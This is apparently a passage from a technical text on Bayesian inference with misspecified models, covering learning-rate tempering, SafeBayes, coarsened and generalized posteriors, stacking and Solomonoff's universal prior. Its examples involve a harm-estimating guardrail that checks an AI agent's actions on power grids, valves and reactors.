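Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, use a simple case that we can apply to the power grid. Suppose engineers estimate the average load on a line from $n$ independent readings. Their model assumes that the readings have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, but the real one is $\sigma^*$. The posterior centres on the average of the readings, which is a good estimate, and has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$. However, the variance of that average across repeated sets of readings is $\sigma^{*2}/n$. If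 the real standard deviation is twice the assumed one, a 95% posterior interval contains the true load only 67% of the time. More readings don't help, because both variances shrink at the same rate.

Frazier, Kohn and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models*, give the general formulas. Let $H$ be the average curvature of the negative log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameter values, and $V$ the variance of its slope from one observation to the next. For large $n$,

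$$\text{posterior variance} \approx \frac{H^{-1}}{n}, \qquad \text{actual variance of the estimate} \approx \frac{H^{-1} V H^{-1}}{n}.$$

If the model is right, $V$ equals $H$ and the two formulas agree. In the line-load example, $H$ is $1/\sigma^2$ and $V$ is $\sigma^{*2}/\sigma^4$.

### A regression in which the posterior goes astray

The regularity conditions matter even in problems that look ordinary. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) found one in which the posterior stayed away from the KL-closest hypothesis for a long time.

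The task was to predict a number from up to 50 inputs, of which only the first four had any effect. The model class contained linear formulas that used the first $p$ inputs, for every $p$ from 0 to 50, all with the same noise variance for every observation. This assumption was true in the control experiment. In the other experiment, each observation had a 50% chance of having all its inputs and its outcome exactly zero, and otherwise its noise had twice the variance it had in the control. The average variance was therefore the same in both experiments, and so was the best hypothesis, which used the four relevant inputs with the right coefficients. It was the closest to the true distribution in KL divergence, made the smallest squared errors and correctly predicted their average size.

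In the control, standard Bayesian inference performed very well. In the experiment with the zeros, which look harmless because they lie exactly on the correct line, the posterior put most of its weight on formulas with many irrelevant inputs. Over the first 100 observations, its squared error averaged about three times that of the best hypothesis, and it also implied a smaller error than it had. It eventually recovered, but later when Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 inputs instead of 50, a change that made no difference in the control. They infer that with unlimited inputs the posterior might never recover, though they haven't proved it.

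The explanation involves convexity. A model class is *convex* if every weighted average of its hypotheses' predictions matches the prediction of some hypothesis in the class. Linear formulas with normally distributed noise don't form a convex class, because an average of several bell curves is usually not a bell curve. The posterior average can therefore predict the data better than any single hypothesis. In a version of the experiment with polynomial curves, the averaged prediction after 50 observations was very narrow at zero, where half the data lay, and off-centre elsewhere. The extra probability it gave to the zeros more than made up for its errors on the other points. Grünwald and van Ommen call this *hypercompression*. The posterior favoured hypotheses that predicted well when averaged, even though each was a poor guide to the outcome on its own.

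Hypercompression, in which the averaged prediction achieves a higher log-likelihood than the best single hypothesis in the class, is also a warning sign. If the class and prior are right, the probability that the averaged prediction beats the hypothesis that generated the data by $K$ units of log-likelihood is at most $e^{-K}$. After about 90 observations, the lead over the best hypothesis was so large that its probability under a correct class and prior would have been below $e^{-30}$.

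Even without hypercompression, misspecification slows learning. In another of their examples, the class contains two coins, which land heads 20% and 80% of the time, and the real coin lands heads 60% of the time. The 80% coin is closer to the truth, but after 50 tosses the posterior still fails to favour it about one time in ten. If the real coin landed heads 80% of the time, this would almost never happen. In a large class, slower learning means that many more bad hypotheses could have the highest posterior probability.

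### The learning rate and SafeBayes

The *tempered posterior* raises the likelihood to a power $\eta$, the *learning rate*:

$$P_\eta(h \mid D) = \frac{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)^{\eta}}{\sum_{h'} P(h')\,P(D \mid h')^{\eta}}.$$

A rate of 1 gives the ordinary posterior, and a rate of 0 gives the prior. At a rate of 0.5, two identical sets of power grid logs count as much as one set would at a rate of 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen choose the rate with an algorithm called SafeBayes:

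1. List some candidate rates. In their main experiments there were 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the observations in order. Before each observation $z_i$, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier ones.
3. Calculate the loss $-\log P(z_i \mid h)$ of each hypothesis on $z_i$, and average the losses using the tempered posterior's weights.
4. Add up these averages over all observations and choose the rate with the smallest total. If several rates tie, take the largest.

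In symbols, the chosen rate is

$$\hat\eta = \arg\min_{\eta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_h P_\eta(h \mid z_1, \dots, z_{i-1})\,\bigl[-\log P(z_i \mid h)\bigr].$$

The third step averages the losses, whereas ordinary Bayesian scoring averages the predictions before taking the logarithm. Suppose the posterior is split equally between a hypothesis that gives the next observation a probability of 0.9 and one that gives it 0.1. Averaging the predictions gives 0.5, for a loss of 0.69, while averaging the two losses gives 1.20. The ordinary score therefore rewards hypercompression, and in the regression experiment it would have picked a rate close to 1. The SafeBayes score favours rates at which the hypotheses with high weight predict well individually.

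In the experiment with the zeros, SafeBayes usually chose a rate of about 0.4. It needed about twice as many observations as in the control to reach the same accuracy, which is the best one could expect when half the observations carry almost no information. In the control, it did only slightly worse than standard Bayes.

Grünwald proved in 2012 that a version of this method converges on the KL-closest hypothesis. The proof requires a limit on how much any two hypotheses can differ in the probability they give to an observation, and the regression models do not satisfy this requirement. The result also applies only to an average of all the posteriors computed along the way. The method takes a lot of computation, since 25 rates and 1,000 observations require 25,000 posteriors. An amortized sampler could draw from them quickly, but only if its training covered all those rates and record lengths.

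### Coarsened posteriors

Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, arrive at tempering by another route. They suppose that some ideal data follow the model and that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted copy. A *coarsened posterior* weights each hypothesis by the probability that it would generate data within a small distance $R$ of the recorded data, instead of exactly those data. If the distance is an estimate of KL divergence and $R$ has an exponential prior with mean $1/\alpha$, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with the rate

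$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}.$$

With few observations, the rate is close to 1. As $n$ grows the rate falls, so the data never count for more than $\alpha$ observations in total.

Miller and Dunson's first example is a laboratory test of whether an experiment succeeds exactly half the time. They put half the prior on "exactly half" and spread the rest evenly over all other success rates. To tolerate recording errors of about 2 percentage points, they set $\alpha$ to 1,250. If such errors raise the recorded share of successes to 51%, then by Miller and Dunson's formulas, the ordinary posterior probability of "exactly half" after 100,000 trials is below one in a million, while the coarsened posterior probability is still about 96%. If the recorded share is 56%, the coarsened posterior probability is less than 1%, because the discrepancy is too big to be a recording error.

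If the true hypothesis is in the class, the cap on the evidence can keep the posterior from concentrating on it. In the reactor case, with $\alpha$ at 20, the contaminant's odds against the stable reaction could never grow by more than about a factor of six, which is what the first twenty runs provide at full weight. The harm estimate would stay at or below about 0.23 even after thousands of runs, although the true harm probability is 0.90. Miller and Dunson acknowledge that coarsened posteriors can be less concentrated than one would like when the model is better than expected. The cap also stops small faults in the data from taking away nearly all of a dangerous hypothesis's weight.

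### Which ways of choosing the rate work

In the line-load example, a rate of $(\sigma/\sigma^*)^2$, or one quarter, would give the posterior the right width. The engineers don't know $\sigma^*$ in advance, so they have to estimate the rate. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with methods by Holmes and Walker, by Lyddon and colleagues, and by Syring and Martin. They measured how often each method's 95% intervals contained the best-fitting parameter values.

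| Method | How it sets the rate | One unknown mean, noise badly understated | Regression with very uneven noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeBayes | Minimizes the sequential loss | Intervals too narrow | Too narrow |
| Holmes and Walker | Matches the expected information gain to that of an ordinary update under a correct model | Too narrow | Too narrow |
| Lyddon and colleagues | Matches the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data | About right | Too narrow |
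| Syring and Martin | Resamples the data and adjusts the rate until 95% of intervals contain the original estimate | About right | About right |

All four methods did well when the misspecification was mild. Syring and Martin's method was the most reliable overall, though it has no formal proof. The test suited that method, which was designed to get the width of intervals right, whereas SafeBayes aims at good predictions. A newer paper, *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* (Onizuka, 2026), gives a formula that, in one important version, never yields a higher rate than Lyddon and colleagues' kind of matching. A lower rate makes intervals wider and so less likely to miss the value being estimated.

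None of the four methods worked in a logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, when the assumed curve was badly wrong. Even with a milder error, the intervals covered the correct value less often as the sample grew. The posterior here was centred in the wrong place, and a learning rate changes its width much more than its centre.

Engineers might instead choose the rate with a predictive check. Zafar and Nicholls proposed taking the lowest rate at which such a check does not reject the model. Le (2026) proves in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that this cannot work in the standard linear model with a flat prior. If the noise variance is known, the check gives the same result at every rate. If it is unknown and has the usual uninformative prior, the result doesn't depend on the data. The method then typically picks the lowest candidate rate. In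 Le's simulations, intervals meant to contain 90% of new observations contained 97% to 99%, and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those from a rate chosen on held-out data. The proof does not cover the complex model of changing word meanings on which Zafar and Nicholls reported promising results.

Using held-out data to choose the rate has its own problems. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, simulated a regression whose model omitted the most important of three inputs. Bayesian cross-validation gave rates that fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$, so 5,000 observations had about as much total weight as 100. A single split into training and test data gave an effectively infinite rate about half the time, which means keeping only the best-fitting parameters and ignoring the prior. With SafeBayes, the rate levelled off at a constant.

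McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, explain why cross-validation is so erratic. They prove that once the posterior has concentrated, its predictions are almost the same at every rate within a fixed range. Small random variation in the data then determines which rate scores best.

As Jewson notes, a single rate cannot in general correct the uncertainty for all parameters, so no method of selecting the rate can overcome this limit. Suppose that the engineers estimate the loads on two lines, and that their model assumes half the real standard deviation for the first line and the correct one for the second. The correct rate is one quarter for the first line and 1 for the second. A rate of one quarter makes the second line's interval twice as wide as it should be, while a rate of 1 leaves the first line's interval half as wide as it should be.

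Frazier and colleagues avoid the problem with a posterior that has no learning rate. They use the slope of the log-likelihood, $m(\theta)$, which is zero at the best fit, and an estimate $W(\theta)$ of how much a single observation's slope varies:

$$P_Q(\theta \mid D) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\,|W(\theta)|^{-1/2} \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{2n}\, m(\theta)^{\top} W(\theta)^{-1} m(\theta)\right).$$

Each parameter's uncertainty now depends on how much the data vary. In the line-load example, the wrong $\sigma$ cancels out of the formula, and the posterior variance becomes the observed variance of the readings divided by $n$. Frazier and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, the posterior width is right for large samples whether or not the model is correct. But the method relies on slopes, so it doesn't work for a list of separate hypotheses such as "spare capacity" and "faulty relay". It also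 leaves the posterior centred on the KL-closest values.

### What tempering does to a harm estimate

In the power-grid example with three hypotheses, a learning rate of 0.5 replaces the relative likelihoods 1, 0.8 and 3.6 with their square roots, 1, 0.89 and 1.90. The faulty relay's posterior weight falls from 30% to 18%.

| Learning rate | Harm estimate, relay in the class | Harm estimate, relay outside the class |
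|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.9% | 1.29% |
| 0.5 | 11.8% | 1.31% |
| 0.25 | 9.2% | 1.32% |
| 0 | 7.2% | 1.33% |

Tempering makes almost no difference when the model class omits the relay, because the estimate is an average of 1% and 2% with or without tempering. When the class includes the relay, tempering lowers the estimate because it discounts the voltage dips, which are evidence of danger.

At a threshold of 5%, the guardrail keeps the line on at every rate in the table, but only because the relay has a fairly high prior. In the earlier variant, where the relay had a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a posterior of 52% after seven sets of logs, the exact harm estimate was 31%. A rate of 0.5 reduces that estimate to 1.8%, so the guardrail lets the agent switch off the line.

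A short calculation shows when this happens. Differentiating the tempered average with respect to the rate gives

$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,P_\eta(\text{harm} \mid a, D) = \mathrm{Cov}_\eta\bigl(\log P(D \mid h),\; P(\text{harm} \mid a, h)\bigr),$$

where the covariance is taken over hypotheses, weighted by the tempered posterior. If the hypotheses that fit the data better also tend to predict more harm, the covariance is positive and lowering the rate lowers the estimate. If the dangerous hypotheses fit worse, lowering the rate raises it. Tempering is therefore cautious only when the data speak against the danger.

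Tempering is most useful when the data seem to count against a harmful hypothesis more strongly than they should. Suppose ten meters on the grid report a quiet week, but all ten copy their readings from one sensor, while every hypothesis treats them as independent. A quiet week is 0.8 times as likely under the weak neighbour as under spare capacity, and 0.6 times as likely under the faulty relay. Counting the same week ten times reduces the relay's weight to about 0.1% and the harm estimate to 1.1%. A learning rate of 0.1 exactly undoes the duplication, so the relay keeps a weight of 6.7%, the estimate is 5.2%, and the guardrail rejects the action. If the duplicated readings had favoured the relay instead, the same rate would have correctly lowered the estimate.

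A team therefore has a good case for tempering if it has a specific reason to think its model overcounts the evidence, such as copied readings or understated noise. A team that only wants a safety margin should not simply lower the rate. It could instead calculate the estimate at several rates, including 1, and use the highest estimate, which is never below the ordinary one.

Tempering also changes the target posterior, but simulation-based calibration tests the sampler on the assumption that the target is the ordinary posterior. So even an exact sampler of a tempered posterior will usually produce the ∩-shaped histogram of a posterior that is too wide. Engineers can avoid this false alarm by testing the sampler at a rate of 1, if it can run at that rate, or by comparing its probabilities with tempered scores, $P(h)\,P(D \mid h)^\eta$.

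### How much to expect of a learning rate

Grünwald and van Ommen expect a strict Bayesian to object that the learning rate is an ad hoc addition to a complete theory, and a strict frequentist to object that nobody should use Bayesian methods with a wrong model. They reply that people already use such methods successfully with models that are obviously wrong, for instance in data compression. Wu and Martin cite a more formal defence by Bissiri and colleagues. When no hypothesis is true, the target of inference is the hypothesis with the smallest expected loss, and multiplying the loss by any positive number doesn't change which hypothesis that is. The analyst therefore has to choose how much weight to give the loss relative to the prior, because the definition of the target doesn't determine it.

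The critics' best evidence concerns large samples. McLatchie and colleagues conclude that tempering can't fix poor calibration caused by a wrong model, because the posterior concentrates on a hypothesis that is itself poorly calibrated. *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces* (2026) finds that tempered and ordinary posteriors concentrate on the same hypotheses, if they concentrate at all. Tempering multiplies every difference in log-likelihood by the same factor, so it doesn't change which hypothesis fits best.

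These results don't contradict the regression experiment, where the ordinary posterior had not yet concentrated. McLatchie and colleagues found that the rate can matter in small samples, and their proof does not cover coarsened posteriors, which never concentrate. It is less clear how often ordinary posteriors fail this way in practice. Grünwald and van Ommen describe their test as "evilly chosen" and say that the question needs further study.

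The rate SafeBayes chooses is not a reliable sign of whether the model class is wrong. Ray and colleagues ran SafeBayes on the wages of 28,155 American men, using a standard model and two versions that each left out a relevant term. It chose rates close to 1 for all three, so a high rate is not evidence that nothing is missing. A low rate doesn't prove misspecification either, because in one of Grünwald and van Ommen's follow-up experiments SafeBayes usually chose one half or one quarter even though the model and the prior were both correct.

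Even when SafeBayes works as intended, it only finds the hypothesis closest to the truth in KL divergence. In linear regression, that hypothesis also makes the smallest squared errors, but in harm estimation it is not guaranteed to minimize the loss that matters. For tasks like this, Grünwald and van Ommen recommend either designing a new model or redefining the likelihood in terms of that loss.

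## Replacing the likelihood or the averaging rule when the model class is wrong

A learning rate changes how much the data count, but hypotheses are still judged by their likelihood. Statisticians can also replace the likelihood with another measure of fit, or choose the hypotheses' weights by how well their weighted combination predicts. Both approaches build on the fact that Bayes' rule solves an optimization problem.

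### Bayes' rule as an optimum

Suppose we may give the hypotheses any weights $q(h)$ that sum to one. The posterior is the choice that minimizes

$$\sum_h q(h)\,\bigl[-\log P(D \mid h)\bigr] + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P).$$

The sum measures how badly the weighted hypotheses fit the data, and the KL divergence measures how far the weights have moved from the prior $P$. Writing both terms under one logarithm gives

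$$\sum_h q(h) \log \frac{q(h)}{P(h)\,P(D \mid h)} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(q \,\|\, P(\cdot \mid D)\bigr) - \log P(D).$$

The last term does not depend on $q$, and the divergence is zero only if $q$ is the posterior.

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, replace the negative log-likelihood with a loss $\ell(h, D)$, which can be any measure of how badly a hypothesis does on the data. The same algebra then gives the *generalized posterior*

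$$q(h) \;\propto\; P(h)\,e^{-w\,\ell(h, D)},$$

where $w$ sets the scale of the loss. They keep the KL divergence as the penalty because they want updates to be coherent: an analyst who updates on Monday's data and then on Tuesday's should end up with the same weights as one who waits and uses both together. They prove that this requirement leaves no other choice.

### One strange reading

In an invented example, an agent proposes to raise the load on a transformer that is either healthy or overheating. Oil temperature readings are assumed to be normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 °C, around a mean of 60 °C if the transformer is healthy and 62 °C if it is overheating. The healthy hypothesis has a prior of 0.8, and under it the action has a 1% probability of causing harm. The overheating hypothesis has a prior of 0.2, and under it that probability is 40%. The six readings on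 record are 60.1, 59.7, 60.4, 59.9, 60.2 and 70.0 °C.

Five readings favour the healthy transformer by about 12,000 to 1. The reading of 70.0 is extremely improbable under both hypotheses, but it is 66 million times more probable under overheating. Under Bayes' rule, that one reading outweighs the rest, and the harm estimate is 40%.

A loss based on the *beta-divergence*, also called the density power divergence, limits the influence of such readings. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) gives it in the form

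$$\ell_\beta(h, D) = \sum_i \left[-\frac{1}{\beta}\,P(x_i \mid h)^{\beta} + \frac{1}{1+\beta}\int P(x \mid h)^{1+\beta}\,dx\right],$$

where $P(x \mid h)$ is a probability density. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the result approaches the ordinary posterior. The integral is the same for both transformer hypotheses, so only the first term matters. The logarithm of a density falls without limit as the density approaches zero, but a positive power of it just approaches zero. With $\beta$ at 0.5, no single reading can change the odds by more than a factor of about 3.5, and the reading of 70.0 hardly changes them at all. The other five now favour the healthy transformer by 41 to 1, and the harm estimate is 1.2%.

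A loss can also come from the decision itself. A guardrail with a threshold of 5% in effect treats accepting a harmful action as 19 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. We can therefore assign each hypothesis a loss of 19 for every harmful action it would have led the guardrail to accept in the past, and a loss of 1 for every harmless action it would have led it to reject. Suppose the six readings come from six earlier load increases, none of which did any damage. The guardrail would have accepted all six under the healthy hypothesis, for a loss of 0, and rejected all six under the overheating hypothesis, for a loss of 6. With $w$ at 1, this favours the healthy hypothesis by $e^6$, or about 400 to 1. If damage had followed the reading of 70.0, the losses would have been 19 and 5, and the evidence would have favoured overheating.

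| Measure of fit | Evidence | Harm estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, all six readings | 5,400 to 1 for overheating | 40% |
| Likelihood, without the last reading | 12,000 to 1 for healthy | 1.0% |
| Beta-divergence, all six readings | 41 to 1 for healthy | 1.2% |
| Decision cost, no damage | 400 to 1 for healthy | 1.0% |
| Decision cost, damage at the last reading | 1.2 million to 1 for overheating | 40% |

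The beta-divergence gave the right answer if the sensor glitched, but it discarded the only warning if the oil actually reached 70 °C for a moment. *Robustness of Bayesian ordinal response model against outliers via divergence approach* (2023) shows the same behaviour for outcomes in ordered categories, where the posterior takes the form it would have had without the outlier. *Principles of Bayesian Inference* suggests that people planning medical treatment may care more about the majority of patients than about extreme cases. A guardrail, by contrast, exists for the extreme cases, and the paper recommends the ordinary log-likelihood for problems in which the tails matter.

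The beta-divergence also uses good readings less efficiently, as the fall from 12,000 to 41 shows. When each observation contains many measurements, every density is tiny, and a badly chosen $\beta$ could make the method ignore most of the data.

The decision cost uses only outcomes, so a faulty thermometer can't distort it, but a real temperature spike that happens to do no damage can't raise the estimate either. Losses of this kind have worked well where outcomes are plentiful. Jewson cites a proof by Jiang and Tanner that using the rate of wrong classifications as the loss improves predictions from misspecified logistic regressions.

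### The scale of the loss

A likelihood has a fixed scale because probabilities must sum to one, but a loss does not. Dividing the transformer costs by ten, to 1.9 and 0.1, would not change which decisions minimize cost. But it would reduce the evidence for the healthy transformer from 400:1 to less than 2:1 and raise the harm estimate from 1.0% to 5.7%, so the guardrail would then reject the action.

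The scale of the beta-divergence seems arbitrary, although *Principles of Bayesian Inference* maintains that its standard form fixes the scale. *β-Cores* (2020) writes the same loss $1+\beta$ times larger, which would make the transformer evidence 266 to 1 instead of 41 to 1. The loss also depends on the units of measurement, because a density is a probability per unit. If the engineers had recorded the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, the original 41 to 1 would have been 16 to 1.

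Bissiri and colleagues describe several ways to choose $w$ without recommending any one of them. The analyst can judge how many observations the prior is worth and scale the loss to match, or set the expected loss from the data equal to the expected loss from the prior before any data arrive. For squared errors and a normal prior, the second method gives exactly the scale of the ordinary Gaussian likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues advise against using it with a flat prior, where it gives $w = 0$ and the data are ignored. The methods for choosing a learning rate can also be used to set $w$. Frazier and colleagues extend their slope-based posterior to general losses, but a decision cost changes in jumps, so it has no useful slope.

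The choice of loss also affects what the weights mean. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, prove that a generalized posterior expresses beliefs in the usual Bayesian sense only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that depends on the data alone. One can check this by adding up $e^{-w\ell}$ over all possible observations, which must give a finite total that is the same for every hypothesis. With the beta-divergence, the total is infinite because all very distant temperatures get nearly the same positive value. In such cases, they interpret the weights as a rule for choosing among hypotheses at random, so the 0.6% weight on overheating is not a 0.6% probability that the transformer is overheating.

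Analysts often compare model classes by the denominator of Bayes' rule, which is unreliable when a loss replaces the likelihood. Adding a constant to the loss changes the denominator without changing any posterior weight, so two teams with identical generalized posteriors could report opposite conclusions about which class is better. McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing predictions instead, and reporting the loss, its units and the method used to choose its scale.

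### Stacking

In *stacking*, analysts choose the weights that give the best combined predictions of held-out data. With $D_{-i}$ for all the data except observation $x_i$, the weights maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_h w_h\,P(x_i \mid h, D_{-i}), \qquad w_h \ge 0,\quad \sum_h w_h = 1.$$

Here $h$ may also stand for a whole model with unknown parameters, which the analysts fit to $D_{-i}$ before predicting $x_i$.

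Suppose a safety valve sticks 40% of the time, and sticks in 20 of 50 tests. The model includes only two hypotheses, both wrong. One is that dirt makes the valve stick 20% of the time, and the other is that a worn seal makes it stick 80% of the time. Each smooth test multiplies the odds of dirt by four, and each sticky one divides them by four. There are ten more smooth tests than sticky ones, so from equal priors the posterior favours dirt by $4^{10}$, or about a million to one. The averaged prediction is then about 20%, half the true rate.

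More data make this worse. With the same share of sticky tests, the averaged prediction is 32% after five tests, 24% after ten and 20% after fifty. Stacking gives dirt two thirds of the weight and the worn seal one third, so the stacked prediction is 40%. Leaving out an observation does not change the hypotheses' predictions in this example, because they have no parameters to fit.

The weights are right for predicting sticking because the engineers fitted them to sticking, but the one third is not the probability that the seal is worn. Suppose an agent now asks to double the pressure, and that the valve would burst with a probability of 90% if the seal is worn and 1% if it is only dirty. Stacking would give a 31% probability of bursting, but nobody has tested the weights on bursting.

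*Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* compares stacking with Bayesian averaging on data centred at 3.4, using eight candidate models centred at the whole numbers from 1 to 8. Bayesian averaging settles on the model centred at 3, while stacking mixes several models and predicts better except in very small samples. The paper then adds copies of the model centred at 4. With equal priors on all listed models, each copy increases the weight that averaging gives to that model's prediction, but stacking is unaffected. Averaging could likewise give extra weight to "the reaction is stable" in a harm estimator if its designers list ten minor variants of that hypothesis and only one contaminant.

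Stacking can work well even when the model class contains the truth. In a test with 15 nested regressions, the largest of which was correct, stacking found the correct one given enough data. Bayesian averaging did not, because of the priors on the regression coefficients. Stacking's main weakness is its performance in small samples. The paper found that held-out scores estimated predictive accuracy poorly when there were fewer than about five observations per parameter.

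A single set of weights may also be wrong for some inputs. Yao describes *hierarchical stacking*, in which the weights vary with the inputs, so one hypothesis can get most of the weight at low pressure and another at high pressure. The weights for groups with little data are estimated partly from the other groups, because separate estimates would be very noisy.

### Posteriors aimed at prediction

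Stacking has no prior to steady the weights. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, restore one by minimizing

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_h q(h)\,P(x_i \mid h) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, P).$$

Bayes' rule solves almost the same problem, but it takes the logarithm of each hypothesis's prediction and then averages. Here the predictions are averaged first, so the loss applies to the combined prediction. In the valve example with equal priors, the worn seal gets a weight of 34% and the prediction is 40.5%. The equal priors pull the weights slightly toward one half.

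If one hypothesis is true, the new posterior concentrates on it much as the ordinary posterior does. If a mixture predicts better than any single hypothesis, McLatchie and colleagues prove that their posterior's predictions approach those of the best mixture. These predictions are calibrated in the limit if some mixture reproduces the true distribution, but generally not otherwise. In one of their regressions, a coefficient was 2 for about half the observations and −2 for the rest. Their posterior captured this split, but a generalized posterior with the same scoring rule did not.

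Grünwald and van Ommen would probably object to scoring the combination, since they built SafeBayes to avoid rewarding hypotheses that predict well only in combination. The right choice depends on the use. A team that wants to know how often the valve sticks should score the combination. But if the team wants to know what is wrong with the valve, perhaps because it will soon take a different action, a mixture of two false diagnoses may mislead it even when the mixture predicts well.

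Jewson lists two related proposals. According to McLatchie and colleagues, *Predictive variational inference* restricts the weights to a convenient family of distributions and can also penalize distance from the ordinary posterior, which makes the result a compromise between prediction and parameter estimation. Shen and colleagues (2025) used a special case for deterministic simulators to keep the simulators' predictions from becoming overconfident as data accumulate.

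All these posteriors are harder to compute than Bayes' rule. There is no simple update for a new observation, so the engineers have to solve the whole problem again. Javeed, Kouri and colleagues (2026), in *Duality and Error for Predictively Oriented Inference*, reduce it to $n+1$ unknowns for $n$ observations, however many hypotheses there are. With the KL penalty, the solution has the form

$$q(h) \;\propto\; P(h)\,\exp\!\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(x_i \mid h)}{\sum_{h'} q(h')\,P(x_i \mid h')}\right),$$

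so a hypothesis gains weight from observations that it predicts better than the mixture does. The calculation still involves an average over the whole prior. If engineers approximate that average with a sampler that misses a mode, the new posterior will miss it too.

| Method | What it can improve | Data it needs | What it approaches as data accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta-divergence | Resistance to a few bad readings | Mostly sound readings | The hypothesis closest in beta-divergence |
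| Decision cost | Decisions at a given threshold | Outcomes of similar past actions, some of them harmful | The hypothesis with the lowest average cost |
| Stacking | Combined predictions | Held-out data that resemble future cases, with several observations per parameter | The best-predicting mixture |
| Prediction-oriented posterior | Combined predictions, with a prior to steady the weights | Independent observations from a stable source | The best-predicting mixture |

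Each method makes the best use of its available hypotheses by its own standard. With the faulty relay missing from the power-grid model, all four would still estimate the harm at between 1% and 2%, because no reweighting of the model's hypotheses can move the estimate outside that range.

### Harms that the held-out data lack

A harm that occurs on average once in 10,000 runs has a 90% chance of being absent from 1,000 held-out runs. If it is absent, a hypothesis that predicts the harm can't score higher on those runs for doing so.

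Stacking can even remove such a hypothesis. Suppose that under one reactor hypothesis accidents never happen in ordinary runs, and under another they happen once in 1,000 runs. If no accidents have been recorded, stacking gives the second hypothesis zero weight, even after a single run, because the first predicts every uneventful run slightly better. Under Bayes' rule with equal priors, the second hypothesis still has 27% of the weight after 1,000 uneventful runs, and the prediction-oriented posterior gives nearly the same figure because of its prior. If the second hypothesis also predicts a 50% chance of an explosion at a higher temperature, it adds 13 percentage points to the estimated chance of an explosion at that temperature under either of these methods, and nothing under stacking.

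*Using stacking* also describes a simpler weighting method that resamples the held-out scores to account for chance variation. The resampling does not help with absent harms because it gives zero probability to anything that has not been observed.

A few accidents in the data may not be enough either. Suppose one model gives a 1-in-10,000 accident its correct probability and a second gives it one in a million. The first model gains only 0.0005 in average log score from this. The second can offset that gain if it gives each ordinary observation a 0.05% higher probability than the first does.

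A prediction-oriented posterior can also give rare mechanisms too little weight. McLatchie and colleagues explain that it weights a hypothesis by the share of the data it describes best. If a contaminant affects two runs in 10,000, the contaminant hypothesis gets a weight of roughly 0.02%. That weight is reasonable for predicting a randomly chosen run, but far too low for evaluating an action that makes the contaminant act every time. A better remedy is to add a hypothesis in which the reactor is usually normal and the contaminant acts under stated conditions. Ordinary Bayesian updating can then give that hypothesis most of the weight if the two runs support it strongly enough.

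Teams that use stacking should score the combined predictions separately on the most dangerous kinds of action. Nold and colleagues do something similar with reading scores from the PISA school survey, checking a stacked model's predictions within subgroups of students. If the records contain no dangerous cases, engineers can score predictions of near misses, such as pressure spikes that subsided, or run small contained experiments. Near misses are only a substitute, because a hypothesis can predict every spike correctly and still be wrong about which ones will end in an explosion.

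## Universal priors over computer programs

Tempering, a new loss and stacking all reweight hypotheses that the designers have already listed. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed a list of every program that computes probabilities for the data. A contaminant, a faulty relay or a new kind of fraud would be in this model class from the start if some program can describe it.

### Solomonoff's prior

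The construction uses a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Suppose we feed such a machine, $U$, a random string of coin flips. Any particular program of $\ell$ bits then comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so short programs are more likely than long ones. Solomonoff's prior gives the data $x$ the probability that the machine's output begins with $x$:

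$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}.$$

As Hutter (2007) explains in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, this is the same, up to a constant factor, as an ordinary Bayesian average over hypotheses $\nu$:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the hypothesis $\nu$, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. No valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most one. Bengio's suggestion to halve the prior with every extra bit follows the same idea.

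Some programs run forever without printing anything, and no procedure can list exactly those that define proper probability distributions. Leonid Levin therefore enlarged the class to include programs that sometimes get stuck, whose probabilities may add up to less than one. A computer can list the members of this larger class one after another.

### What the prior achieves

A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them. If the true distribution $\mu$ is computable, it is one of the hypotheses in the sum, and so

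$$\xi(x) \ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\,\mu(x) \quad\text{for every } x.$$

Hutter calls this property *dominance*. Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 \xi(x) \;\le\; -\log_2 \mu(x) + K(\mu).$$

The left side is the universal predictor's total log loss on the data, in bits. It exceeds the loss of someone who knew the true distribution by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the record grows. The same step leads to a bound on the total prediction error:

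$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}[h_t] \le K(\mu)\ln 2, \qquad h_t = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{\xi(a \mid x_{<t})} - \sqrt{\mu(a \mid x_{<t})}\right)^2.$$

The error $h_t$ compares the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next observation $a$, given the earlier ones $x_{<t}$. Since the sum over all $t$ is finite, the predictions converge to the true probabilities.

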